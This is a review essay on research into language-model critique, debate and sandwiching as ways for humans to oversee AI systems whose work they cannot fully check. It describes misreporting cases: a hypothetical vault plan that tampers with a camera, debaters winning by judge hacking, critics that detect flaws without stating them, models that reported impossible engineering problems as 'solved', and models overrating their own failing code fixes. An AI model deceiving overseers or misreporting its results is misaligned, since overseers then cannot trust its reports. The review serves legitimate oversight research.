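# Language-model critique and debate as ways of finding flaws: what the experiments show

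## How flaw finding by critics and debaters is tested

Critique and debate are two ways to supervise an AI system whose work its overseers cannot fully check. In critique, a language model reads an answer and writes down what is wrong with it. In debate, two models argue against each other, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Both belong to scalable oversight, a research field that looks for supervision methods that stay reliable when AI systems know more than their supervisors.

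An overseer who must accept or reject an AI's plan can ask questions about it, but does not know which ones would expose its flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the choice of a holiday as an example. An AI recommends Bali, and the traveller asks about the weather and the beaches and gets true, encouraging answers. The traveller does not ask about their passport, which will not arrive before the flight.

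*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a much harder, hypothetical case in which an AI guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. The AI searches through sequences of actions, many too complicated for people to follow, and picks one for which the predicted camera footage looks good. The footage might look good because the plan tampers with the camera. The overseers would like a truthful reporter, a hypothetical system that answers any question honestly from what the AI knows. They could ask it whether the camera shows what is really in the room. If it answered "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

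Such a reporter is hard to train. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations a system that predicts what a human would believe scores as well as one that reports the truth. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors have since defined the problem formally. Even if the reporter existed, it would answer only what it was asked, so somebody would have to think to ask about the camera. A catch-all question ("is anything wrong with this plan?") works poorly because what counts as wrong depends on what the overseer cares about. Christiano and colleagues restricted their proposal to narrower questions of fact, which leave out, for instance, subtle manipulation of the overseer. Critics and debaters might supply the missing questions.

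### Why checking a flaw might be easier than finding it

The whole approach assumes that a flaw is easier to check than to find. The traveller might never think of the passport, but can settle the matter with one phone call once somebody mentions it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made this point about computer code, writing that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Leike (2023), one of their co-authors, treated it in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* as a case of a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match that they could not play in. Leike acknowledged exceptions such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

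Checking a whole answer may take a lot of work even where checking one stated flaw takes little. Some whole answers are also easy to check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives the example of a claimed eigenvector, which a student can substitute into the equation $Av = \lambda v$ without knowing how anyone found it. Research-level arguments and loosely specified modelling problems have no such bounded check, and verifying them takes the full competence of someone who could have done the work. Where checking is easier than solving, how much easier depends on the task. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models made when they searched for hard-to-find information and when they verified a candidate answer. Verification took fewer calls on most of these tasks, by a margin that grew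 with difficulty, though the paper notes that for some other kinds of task checking takes almost as much work as solving.

The case for a critic is strongest where the overseer has no list of things to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that drawing up that list is itself a generation task. It requires the overseer to recall what matters, which is harder than recognising it. A traveller who forgets to put a passport on a packing list, for example, can recognise that it belongs there once a critic names it.

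A human judge may be unable to evaluate a flaw even after it is pointed out. Irving and colleagues noted that the flaw may be too subtle, and that an alleged flaw can have flaws of its own, which someone must point out in turn. A debater on the wrong side can also build a long, complicated argument to which the honest debater has no short rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) traces this obfuscated-arguments problem to work by Barnes and Christiano in 2020.

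### Critique, debate and consultancy step by step

Critique is the simplest of the three. The critic receives a question and an answer and writes a criticism of the answer. For example, if the question is "Where should I go on holiday?" and the answer is "Bali", the critic might write that the passport will not arrive in time. A person then decides whether the criticism is valid and what to do about the answer. Saunders and colleagues also trained their models to judge, yes or no, whether an answer contains any flaw and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. They needed both tasks because their critic had to write something even about a perfect answer, and because a model can be better at telling that an answer is bad than at saying what is wrong with it (the detection-critique gap). Nothing in the procedure corrects a mistaken critic, so the traveller may give up Bali unnecessarily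 if an expedited passport service exists.

Debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing out flaws in an answer. In the game that Irving and colleagues defined, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has conceded that Bali beat its first answer. This rule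 keeps debates short because the two sides follow one line of dispute instead of covering every consideration.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. It also includes a theoretical argument about which problems a limited judge could decide with the help of debate. Suppose the judge is an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Alone, $H$ can decide the problems in the class P. If one agent may offer a proposed solution $x$ for $H$ to check, the pair can decide the problems in NP, written $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$. If an opponent may then reply with $y$, they can decide problems of the form $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$, which means that there is an $x$ that no reply defeats. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of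 the question, debate can decide the problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

For example, in a debate about how many primes lie below some enormous number, one debater states the total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent names that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The theorem assumes debaters who play perfectly. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and left the question of whether human judges are good enough to experiments. A debater trained to please a real judge might instead learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking.

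In the original game, the debaters choose their answers. Many later experiments start from a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign one to each debater. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran that version and an "open" one, in which one debater defends the answer the model would give. In a proposer-critic debate, one model gives its own answer and the other assesses or attacks it, with no assigned pair of answers.

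Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. A traveller whose consultant argues for Bali has no opponent to raise the passport problem and must think of it unaided. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced the comparison. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk, describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. In the usual version, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who believes everything scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, so a trusting judge does well if the model is usually right.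 *Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends considering open consultancy as a baseline and testing cases in which the judge starts out with a wrong belief.

### Judge accuracy, recall and precision

Experiments on debate and consultancy mainly measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the known right answer. This figure means little without the direct-answering baseline, the same judge's accuracy with no help from a stronger model. If debate beats consultancy but not this baseline, it has not made the judge more accurate.

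Evaluating a critic requires measuring both recall, the share of real flaws that it finds, and precision, the share of its reported flaws that are real. Suppose that 10 of 100 plans are seriously flawed. A critic finds the flaw in 8 of those 10, but also wrongly objects to 27 of the 90 sound plans. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 23%, because only 8 of its 35 objections are real.

How useful such a critic is depends on whether the overseer can tell a real objection from a false one. An overseer who can loses only the time spent on the 27 false alarms, while one who cannot must either reject 27 sound plans or start ignoring the critic. Either way, passing the critic's review is evidence that a plan is sound, since only 2 of the 65 plans that passed are flawed (3%, compared with 10% before the review).

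Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If the same critic reviews 100 plans, 50 of them flawed, it finds 40 of the flawed plans and wrongly objects to 15 of the sound ones. Its precision rises to 73%, although the critic has not improved. An experiment in which half of the answers are wrong will therefore overstate the critic's precision in work where serious flaws are rare.

### Three sources of known answers

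All of these calculations assume that somebody knows which plans are flawed. Without that knowledge, an experimenter cannot tell whether a critic has found a real error or invented one, or whether a judge is right or has only been persuaded. Leike explained why good test tasks are hard to find. They should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to evaluate directly, and have known answers, but tasks with the first two properties usually lack the third.

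One solution is to plant flaws. Leike proposed a randomised trial in which the experimenter takes a real request and a model's response to it, damages the response, and shows each evaluator either the original or the damaged version. Some evaluators have an assistant and some do not, and the experimenter compares how often each group finds the damage. This measures recall on planted flaws and what the assistance adds to it, but not recall on natural flaws, which a model or person introduces without being asked to. A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might learn to detect alterations in general, and Leike agreed that this was a good point. He added that an AI assistant might recognise the kind of answer an AI gives when asked to spoil one, and that flaws introduced by people are often not difficult to find. Precision is also hard to measure, because an objection to some other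 part of the response may be correct.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid these disagreements. Saunders and colleagues used sums of six-digit numbers. A valid critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one, so a short program can mark every answer and critique. Multiple-choice questions make debates checkable too. The debate experiment in Irving and colleagues' original paper used images of handwritten digits whose labels were known. An honest and a dishonest program saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, also a program, that saw nothing else. The judge was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen this way and 59.4% with six random pixels. The debaters had evidence that the judge could not see, and Irving and colleagues presented this information gap as a substitute for debaters who reason better than the judge. Checkable tasks give exact scores, but a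 judge choosing between two options can be right by luck. These tasks also leave out problems with no answer key, such as evaluating a new plan for running a company or a power grid.

Alternatively, experts can check which of a critic's objections to ordinary work are correct. This gives the most direct evidence about natural flaws and measures the critic's precision on them. It can't measure full recall, because nobody knows how many flaws both the critic and the experts missed. It also can't be used on work the experts aren't competent to judge, where overseers would most want the help.

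### Sandwiching experiments

Experts also assess results in a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the design and ran a first, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts. When the participants are satisfied, the experts assess the result, and if it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that succeeds on the first attempt, so that people could use it where there are no experts to consult.

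Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by allowing participants only to chat with a fixed model and by using answer keys instead of experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
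| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together did better than either alone, even though the model was unreliable and had no special training as a critic or debater. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task after the researchers excluded one from each group who had beaten the model unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone overseeing a novel plan would not have that feedback. Participants were also sometimes confidently wrong. Of the MMLU answers on which the group vote reached its maximum confidence, 81% were correct.

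Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software development, measuring how close non-experts come to the results of expert supervision when they direct a model that writes the program.

A critic's recall or a judge's accuracy measured with models from before 2025 is weak evidence about later models until somebody repeats the measurement. One of those earlier models, the assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, got 57% of the MMLU questions right when it answered directly.

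## Critics of summaries, and the flaws models detect but do not state

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model's written criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. They used topic-based summarisation, in which a summary answers a question about one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. One answer gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom is in a video game. Readers can confirm this from the end of the story, which mentions Minecraft.

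People can evaluate such summaries unaided within about ten minutes, so the task is only a proxy for work that overseers can't evaluate. But it lets researchers compare the flaws people find alone with those they find with a model's suggestions.

The critic was the same model that wrote the summaries. It learned by imitating examples from paid labelers, who had written more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. It learned to summarise, to criticise, to judge both answers and critiques, and to rewrite an answer with or without a critique. Saunders and colleagues trained it on all these tasks together because they expected the critic would then be able to recognise any mistake that the summariser could, whereas a separate, weaker critic might overlook some.

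### What people found with the critic's help

In the main experiment, labelers received a question and a summary and wrote as many criticisms as they could, reading only as much of the source text as they needed. The texts were longer than any in the critic's training, so that there would be more to overlook. Some labelers worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated them to be. These labelers could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

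The model wrote some of the summaries, and a labeler wrote both honest and deliberately misleading ones. A misleading summary had to contain a severe flaw that takes readers a long time to find, such as contradicting an obscure part of the text or omitting an important detail. Each of the three kinds of summary appeared with and without help, which made six conditions, and a different labeler handled each one.

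Labelers who were shown the model's critiques listed about 50% more criticisms than labelers working alone, for all three kinds of summary, and spent about the same time on each criticism. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and rated those summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6. Minor criticisms increased the most, but major and critical ones also became more common. Most of the model's critiques were about something the summary had left out.

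The labelers might have listed more criticisms because they accepted bad suggestions, not because they found more flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. A misleading critique of a good summary can look like a valid critique of a poor one, and a labeler who has read only part of the text may be unable to tell them apart. Asking more labelers would not help if they all made the same mistake.

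The deliberately misleading summaries solved this problem because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Each writer recorded the intended flaw, then checked whether the other labelers had found it and judged whether their remaining criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
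| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms the author had not planned, per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, whereas it should have dropped if the labelers had just become more gullible. The rise in the share of planted flaws found, from 27% to 45%, is also unlikely to be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about five points. Even so, labelers who were shown eight suggestions missed more than half of the planted flaws.

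The evidence on natural flaws is weaker. The last row of the table counts valid objections that the author had not planned, and its increase of 0.06 is about the same size as the standard errors (0.05 without help and 0.06 with it). Nobody independently knew what was wrong with the honest summaries or the model's own. Some of the additional criticisms were surely correct, but the experiment doesn't show how many. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that some were nit-picky, and that labelers agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful.

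It's also unclear how much the criticisms would improve an overseer's decisions. Before settling on this design, Saunders and colleagues had asked labelers to choose the better of two answers, and treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques made the labelers' choices measurably more accurate, but model-written critiques produced only a small improvement, within the noise. An overseer who must accept or reject a plan is in a similar position to those labelers, and is helped by a list of objections only if it leads to a better decision.

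The critic had also learned from the same pool of labelers it was helping. It could remind a hurried labeler of something a careful colleague would have written, but Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to raise an objection that no labeler would have raised. Overseers might need that kind of objection when no human can evaluate a plan. OpenAI's later critic, CriticGPT, critiqued computer code instead of summaries.

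### Measuring what a critic leaves unsaid

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This doesn't show whether a critic states every flaw it detects. A model might give a high probability that a summary is flawed and then write a critique that mentions only a minor problem, such as the choice of a pronoun.

Detection and critique are awkward to compare because one produces a number and the other a piece of text. Saunders and colleagues put them on the same scale by using each to choose between two answers to the same question:

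- For generation, they took one of the model's answers at random.
- For detection, they took whichever of two answers the model considered less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how valid and severe each critique was, and they took the answer with the less damaging one.

The detection-critique gap is the difference in quality between the answers that the second and third methods select. Comparing answers to the same question has an advantage over measuring how often the detector is right, because a detector could score well on that measure by recognising which questions are hard, without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

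Suppose that a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and that its two attempts at a question are independent. Both attempts are right with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and both are wrong with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. In the remaining 48% of cases exactly one is right, and only there does the choice matter. If $q$ is the chance of picking the right answer in those cases, the accuracy after choosing is

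$$0.36 + 0.48q.$$

Choosing at random ($q = 0.5$) gives 60% accuracy, as it should, and choosing perfectly gives 84%. If choosing by detection gives the right choice 85% of the time ($q = 0.85$), accuracy is 76.8%. If choosing by critique does so 70% of the time ($q = 0.7$), accuracy is 69.6%, or 7.2 points lower. The model has information that would prevent some wrong choices, but its critiques do not convey that information to the person.

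The gap also depends on how often the model answers correctly. If it answers 90% of questions correctly, only 18% of pairs contain exactly one right answer, so the same two values of $q$ produce a gap of 2.7 points. The accuracy gap can therefore shrink because the model's answers improve, even if its critiques remain just as incomplete.

Saunders and colleagues measured the gap on summaries, using human ratings and comparisons, and on artificial tasks that a program could mark. The gap was positive on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. A critique names a clause that fails. The gap was negative on six-digit addition and on RACE, meaning that critiques led to better choices than the detection score did. In RACE, the model answers two questions about a text, and a critique corrects one of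 the answers.

A negative gap seems odd because a model that can name a flaw should be able to detect it. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their method gave the critic an advantage, though they did not test this. The critic can guess without harm because the marking program throws out any claim that a correct digit is wrong. Nothing throws out the detector's false alarms in the same way. In practice, a critic has this advantage only if the overseer can check each objection.

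On summaries, the gap between the flaws models detect and the flaws they state stayed roughly constant as models became larger. It may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on RACE. These results give no evidence that scale alone would close the gap on realistic work.

More critiques also did not close the gap between the flaws the model could detect and those it stated. People made better choices when shown eight critiques of each summary instead of one, but they still seemed to do worse than the model's own judgments of which summaries were flawed. In another test, the model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. It wrote several critiques of each, and the summary whose best critique scored lower for helpfulness counted as the honest one. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques, then appeared to level off below what the model achieved by directly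 judging whether each summary was flawed.

I would hesitate to read the whole gap as a store of specific objections that the critic kept to itself.

The detector might recognise a labeler's writing style, for example, and infer that this labeler's summaries tend to be poor. This would help it choose but would not give a critic a flaw to name.

The gap between the flaws a model detects and those it states still matters for plans. In the vault example of Christiano and colleagues, a model might internally rate a plan as very likely to be bad, while its written critiques cover only the plan's cost and length. Overseers who read those critiques might approve a plan that tampers with the camera. They could instead reject any plan with a bad detection score, but they could not check the score, and the detector would have learned from human verdicts on cases that humans understood.

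Critique might also find flaws that a trained detector would miss. Saunders and colleagues give the example of an undiscovered security vulnerability. People would label the vulnerable code as safe, so a detector trained on their labels would learn to pass it. A critic could still point to the vulnerability, and a person could then confirm that it was real. The critic must be able to explain the problem, however, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some problems into words.

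### Separating the verdict from the reason

A test that scores only verdicts cannot reveal a gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to critique them. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, for rating a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct. Two newer tests of proof checking distinguish a correct verdict from a correct critique. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses expert comments to judge whether a model has identified the correct mathematical issue, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a separate error category for models that rightly reject a proof but fail to locate the mistake. Some training methods also make this distinction. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic first to detect errors and then to give useful suggestions, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) adds a check on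 the criticisms themselves to reduce the number of invented issues.

An experiment with recent models found the opposite mismatch, in which models stated a flaw and then ignored it in their verdict. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair contained a sound problem and a version made physically impossible by a single changed value or assumption, such as a load greater than the one at which the beam collapses. The prompt did not mention this possibility, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

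Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, received 90 impossible problems between them and failed to reject 12. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as solved. Several of the problems concerned a beam resting on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The mechanics implied that one end of the beam lifts off, but the problem gave a gauge reading that showed that end moving down. The model noted the contradiction, disregarded the reading and carried on. Software that read only the reported status would miss the flaw, which an engineer could learn of by reading the whole reply.

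Detection without explanation was rare in this experiment. Excluding one model that refused problems because they were hard to compute by hand, the models made 279 correct rejections and named the planted flaw in 275 of them. This is encouraging, but only for flaws that lie in the question rather than the model's own answer and that an independent calculation can expose. The three models did worse on a set of 20 simpler problem pairs, where they failed to reject a flawed problem 23 times and stated the flaw in only 11 of those replies. The other 12 replies don't show whether the model had detected anything. AI raters decided which replies stated a flaw, and no human checked their classifications.

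The wording of the verdict also mattered. When Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the defect and a reason, three rejected significantly more impossible problems, and three solved fewer of the sound ones. Telling a model to look for flaws can therefore make it report more of them but also worsen its other work.

### Models reviewing their own work

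The critic in the summary experiment was reviewing its own model's work, which raises the question of why a model that can recognise a flaw did not avoid it. One answer is again that checking is easier than producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes several kinds of case that researchers group under the name "generation-verification gap".

Early attempts to exploit this by having models correct themselves had limited success. Saunders and colleagues found that their larger models could improve their own summaries. Rewriting with a critique seemed to beat rewriting without one only when the model first selected the best of several critiques, and selecting the best of several rewrites made without critiques appeared to work better still. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback. Song (2026)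 recounts that finding in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, and notes that Kamoi and colleagues attributed such failures to the step of detecting the error.

A model that does not correct its own error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not apply it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measuring how often the model still reached the right answer. Suppose it did so 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 28% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. The model would then have the relevant knowledge in most cases but use it only about a third as often on its own work. Tsui calls this shortfall the blind spot, and here it would be $1 - 28/80 = 65\%$.

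Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, which is strong evidence that the models could already correct many of these errors. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length, had a small or negative blind spot. Tsui traced the difference to training examples, since ordinary ones almost never show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it.

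The figure of 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted. He also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. Changing the apparent author was therefore not enough for them to catch the large majority of natural errors, which they may have lacked the knowledge to recognize. Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch. They are also a reason not to estimate recall on natural flaws from a test with planted ones.

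Models can also judge their own work less accurately in the conversation where they produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for software problems and then rated how likely each fix was to be correct. Automated tests established which fixes worked. When a model rated its fix in a fresh conversation, a working fix had a 99% chance of receiving a higher rating than a failing one. This fell to 92% when the model rated the fix in its next reply in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. Compared with the fresh conversation, ratings rose most for failing fixes.

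Explicitly telling a model that it had written the fix made little difference. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model had in fact written the fix. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they allowed a model more reasoning. Tsui found only a small blind spot in reasoning models, but the two experiments measured different things. A model may well repair a slip in the middle of its reasoning and still overrate a finished piece of work. A test that uses a fixed set of examples written by others would miss the bias, so developers could overestimate how well a model will monitor itself.

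A fresh conversation removes this bias but not the gaps in the model's knowledge. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models checking their own answers with models checking answers from other models in the same family or from other families. Using 37 open models and nine sets of problems, they measured how much more often accepted answers were right than answers overall. If a model is right 60% of the time and 70% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is ten percentage points.

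Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. As models became better at solving problems, they also became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from rechecking their answers because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older families. The checkers gave only verdicts, so the results show how well they detected flaws but not whether a model from another family would explain them better.

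A model sometimes finds its own errors about as well as other models do. *ACT as Human* (2025) had models look for errors in GPT-4o's answers to questions about images. GPT-4o found 160 of its own errors, while five other models found between 149 and 170. A random selection of the same size would have caught 85.

Song compared reviews by the same model and by a different model on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently wrote all 30 pieces. A fresh session of the same model did about as well as GPT-5.4, with no significant difference on a score that combines recall and precision. But they found partly different errors, and both found only 41% of the errors that either one found. One review from each model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model.

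Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit of a second model may come mainly from its being more capable, rather than from its being different. The study also has a single author, Song, who could not verify some of the records of the same-model reviews. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among larger and more accurate models. An overseer who adds a second capable critic from a different developer may therefore get a less independent check than expected.

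## CriticGPT and bugs in model-written code

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate criticisms that people had written. Two years later, another OpenAI team trained a critic called CriticGPT on people's ratings of its criticisms and used it to review code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model it reviewed were both versions of GPT-4, and almost all the questions and answers came from the data that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT.

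CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer it objects to, and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". Its code tested whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT objected that a directory with a similar name would also pass. For example, the path of any file in "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir". A programmer who had overlooked this could confirm it in a minute. The same critique also complained that the function opens files only for reading, although the request did not mention writing to them.

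### Training a critic on planted bugs

CriticGPT's training began with contractors inserting subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They then explained each bug as if they had found it while reviewing a colleague's work. McAleese and colleagues also asked them to test each bug on a critic model and check that the model missed it in at least one of three tries.

This rule removes easy bugs but keeps some that the critic can find. If the critic finds a bug with probability $p$ on each independent try, the bug passes with probability $1 - p^3$. A bug that the critic finds half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it finds 90% of the time passes 27% of the time. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. They replaced the contractors' critic twice as training progressed,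 so some bugs had got past ChatGPT and others an early CriticGPT.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the damaged code: three from models and the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented bug, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings. McAleese and colleagues then trained the critic with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

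McAleese and colleagues also collected ratings on undamaged answers for some of the training data. But a rater who does not know what is wrong with a piece of code may prefer the better-written critique, fail to check an obscure claim, or not notice that both critiques missed the main problem. Many ordinary answers also have no serious flaw to find. Two raters agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without the damaged code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. However, GPT-4 did the rating in that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the tests with human raters.

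A critic trained this way might learn to spot signs of editing, as a member of Leike's audience had suggested about planted flaws in general. McAleese and colleagues looked for such signs by training separate models to classify code as damaged or undamaged. Small models did poorly, and accuracy improved smoothly with size, so the bugs had no obvious giveaway. There could still be a subtle giveaway that only large models detect, but a critic gets credit for a planted bug only if it describes the bug.

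The classifier results also complicate the detection-critique gap. McAleese and colleagues took the 10% of cases in which their largest classifier was most confidently wrong and found that critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. The classifier's score therefore left out much of what the models could find. Saunders and colleagues had worried about the opposite case, in which critics state less than the model detects. McAleese and colleagues left the gap to future work.

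The extra training improved bug finding more than using a moderately larger model would have. McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and estimated that a model with ordinary ChatGPT training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT on planted bugs. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies to the kind of bugs CriticGPT was trained on.

### The search that trades precision for recall

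Reinforcement learning led CriticGPT to report fewer nonexistent bugs than ChatGPT, but also to raise fewer points. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues corrected for this with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic keep looking for problems after it would otherwise have stopped.

The search begins by adding the mark that opens a quotation to an empty critique. The critic now has to quote some part of the answer and comment on it. It writes four versions, and the reward model picks the best two. For each of these two, the program removes the end marker, adds another quotation mark, and has the critic write four continuations. The program again keeps the best two of the resulting eight and repeats the step until it has completed four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and each of the three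 later rounds produces eight, so the number of candidates is

$$4 \times (2 \times 3 + 1) = 28.$$

The program then chooses one of the 28 by adding a bonus for length to the reward model's score:

$$\text{total} = \text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

Suppose one critique has two quoted passages and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five and scores 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the program chooses the short critique. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and it chooses the long one. A longer critique is more likely to mention both the real bug and one that does not exist, so raising $\lambda$ increases recall but lowers precision. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't require retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages, and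 used the setting that averaged four for most of their results.

McAleese and colleagues do not know which search setting is best for their intended purpose of helping people produce ratings that train better models. Finding out would require a complete round of labelling and training at each setting, which they judged too expensive. The search also needs a good critic to start from. When they applied it to ChatGPT, the critiques became more comprehensive, but no setting made them very precise.

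### Planted bugs, natural bugs and the contractors' results

McAleese and colleagues tested critics on planted bugs held out of training and on natural bugs. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT's programming answers, in cases where a human rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem. Neither set is a representative sample of the errors an overseer would face.

The planted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data, which gives it an advantage over ChatGPT and perhaps over people. CriticGPT had learned not to report many types of error that contractors rarely planted. The requirement that a critic miss each bug at least once works against this advantage, since it removed bugs that critics find reliably. Planted bugs were also more severe than natural ones on average, and harder for people to find.

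The natural bugs have a different limitation, because a person had already caught every one of them. The set leaves out the errors that human reviewers miss, which are the ones an overseer most needs a critic to find. Results on this set therefore overstate how well people find bugs on their own.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to write critiques so they could compare people with critic models. The contractors came from the pool that labels data for ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined 4% of the time and spent a median of about 50 minutes per task.

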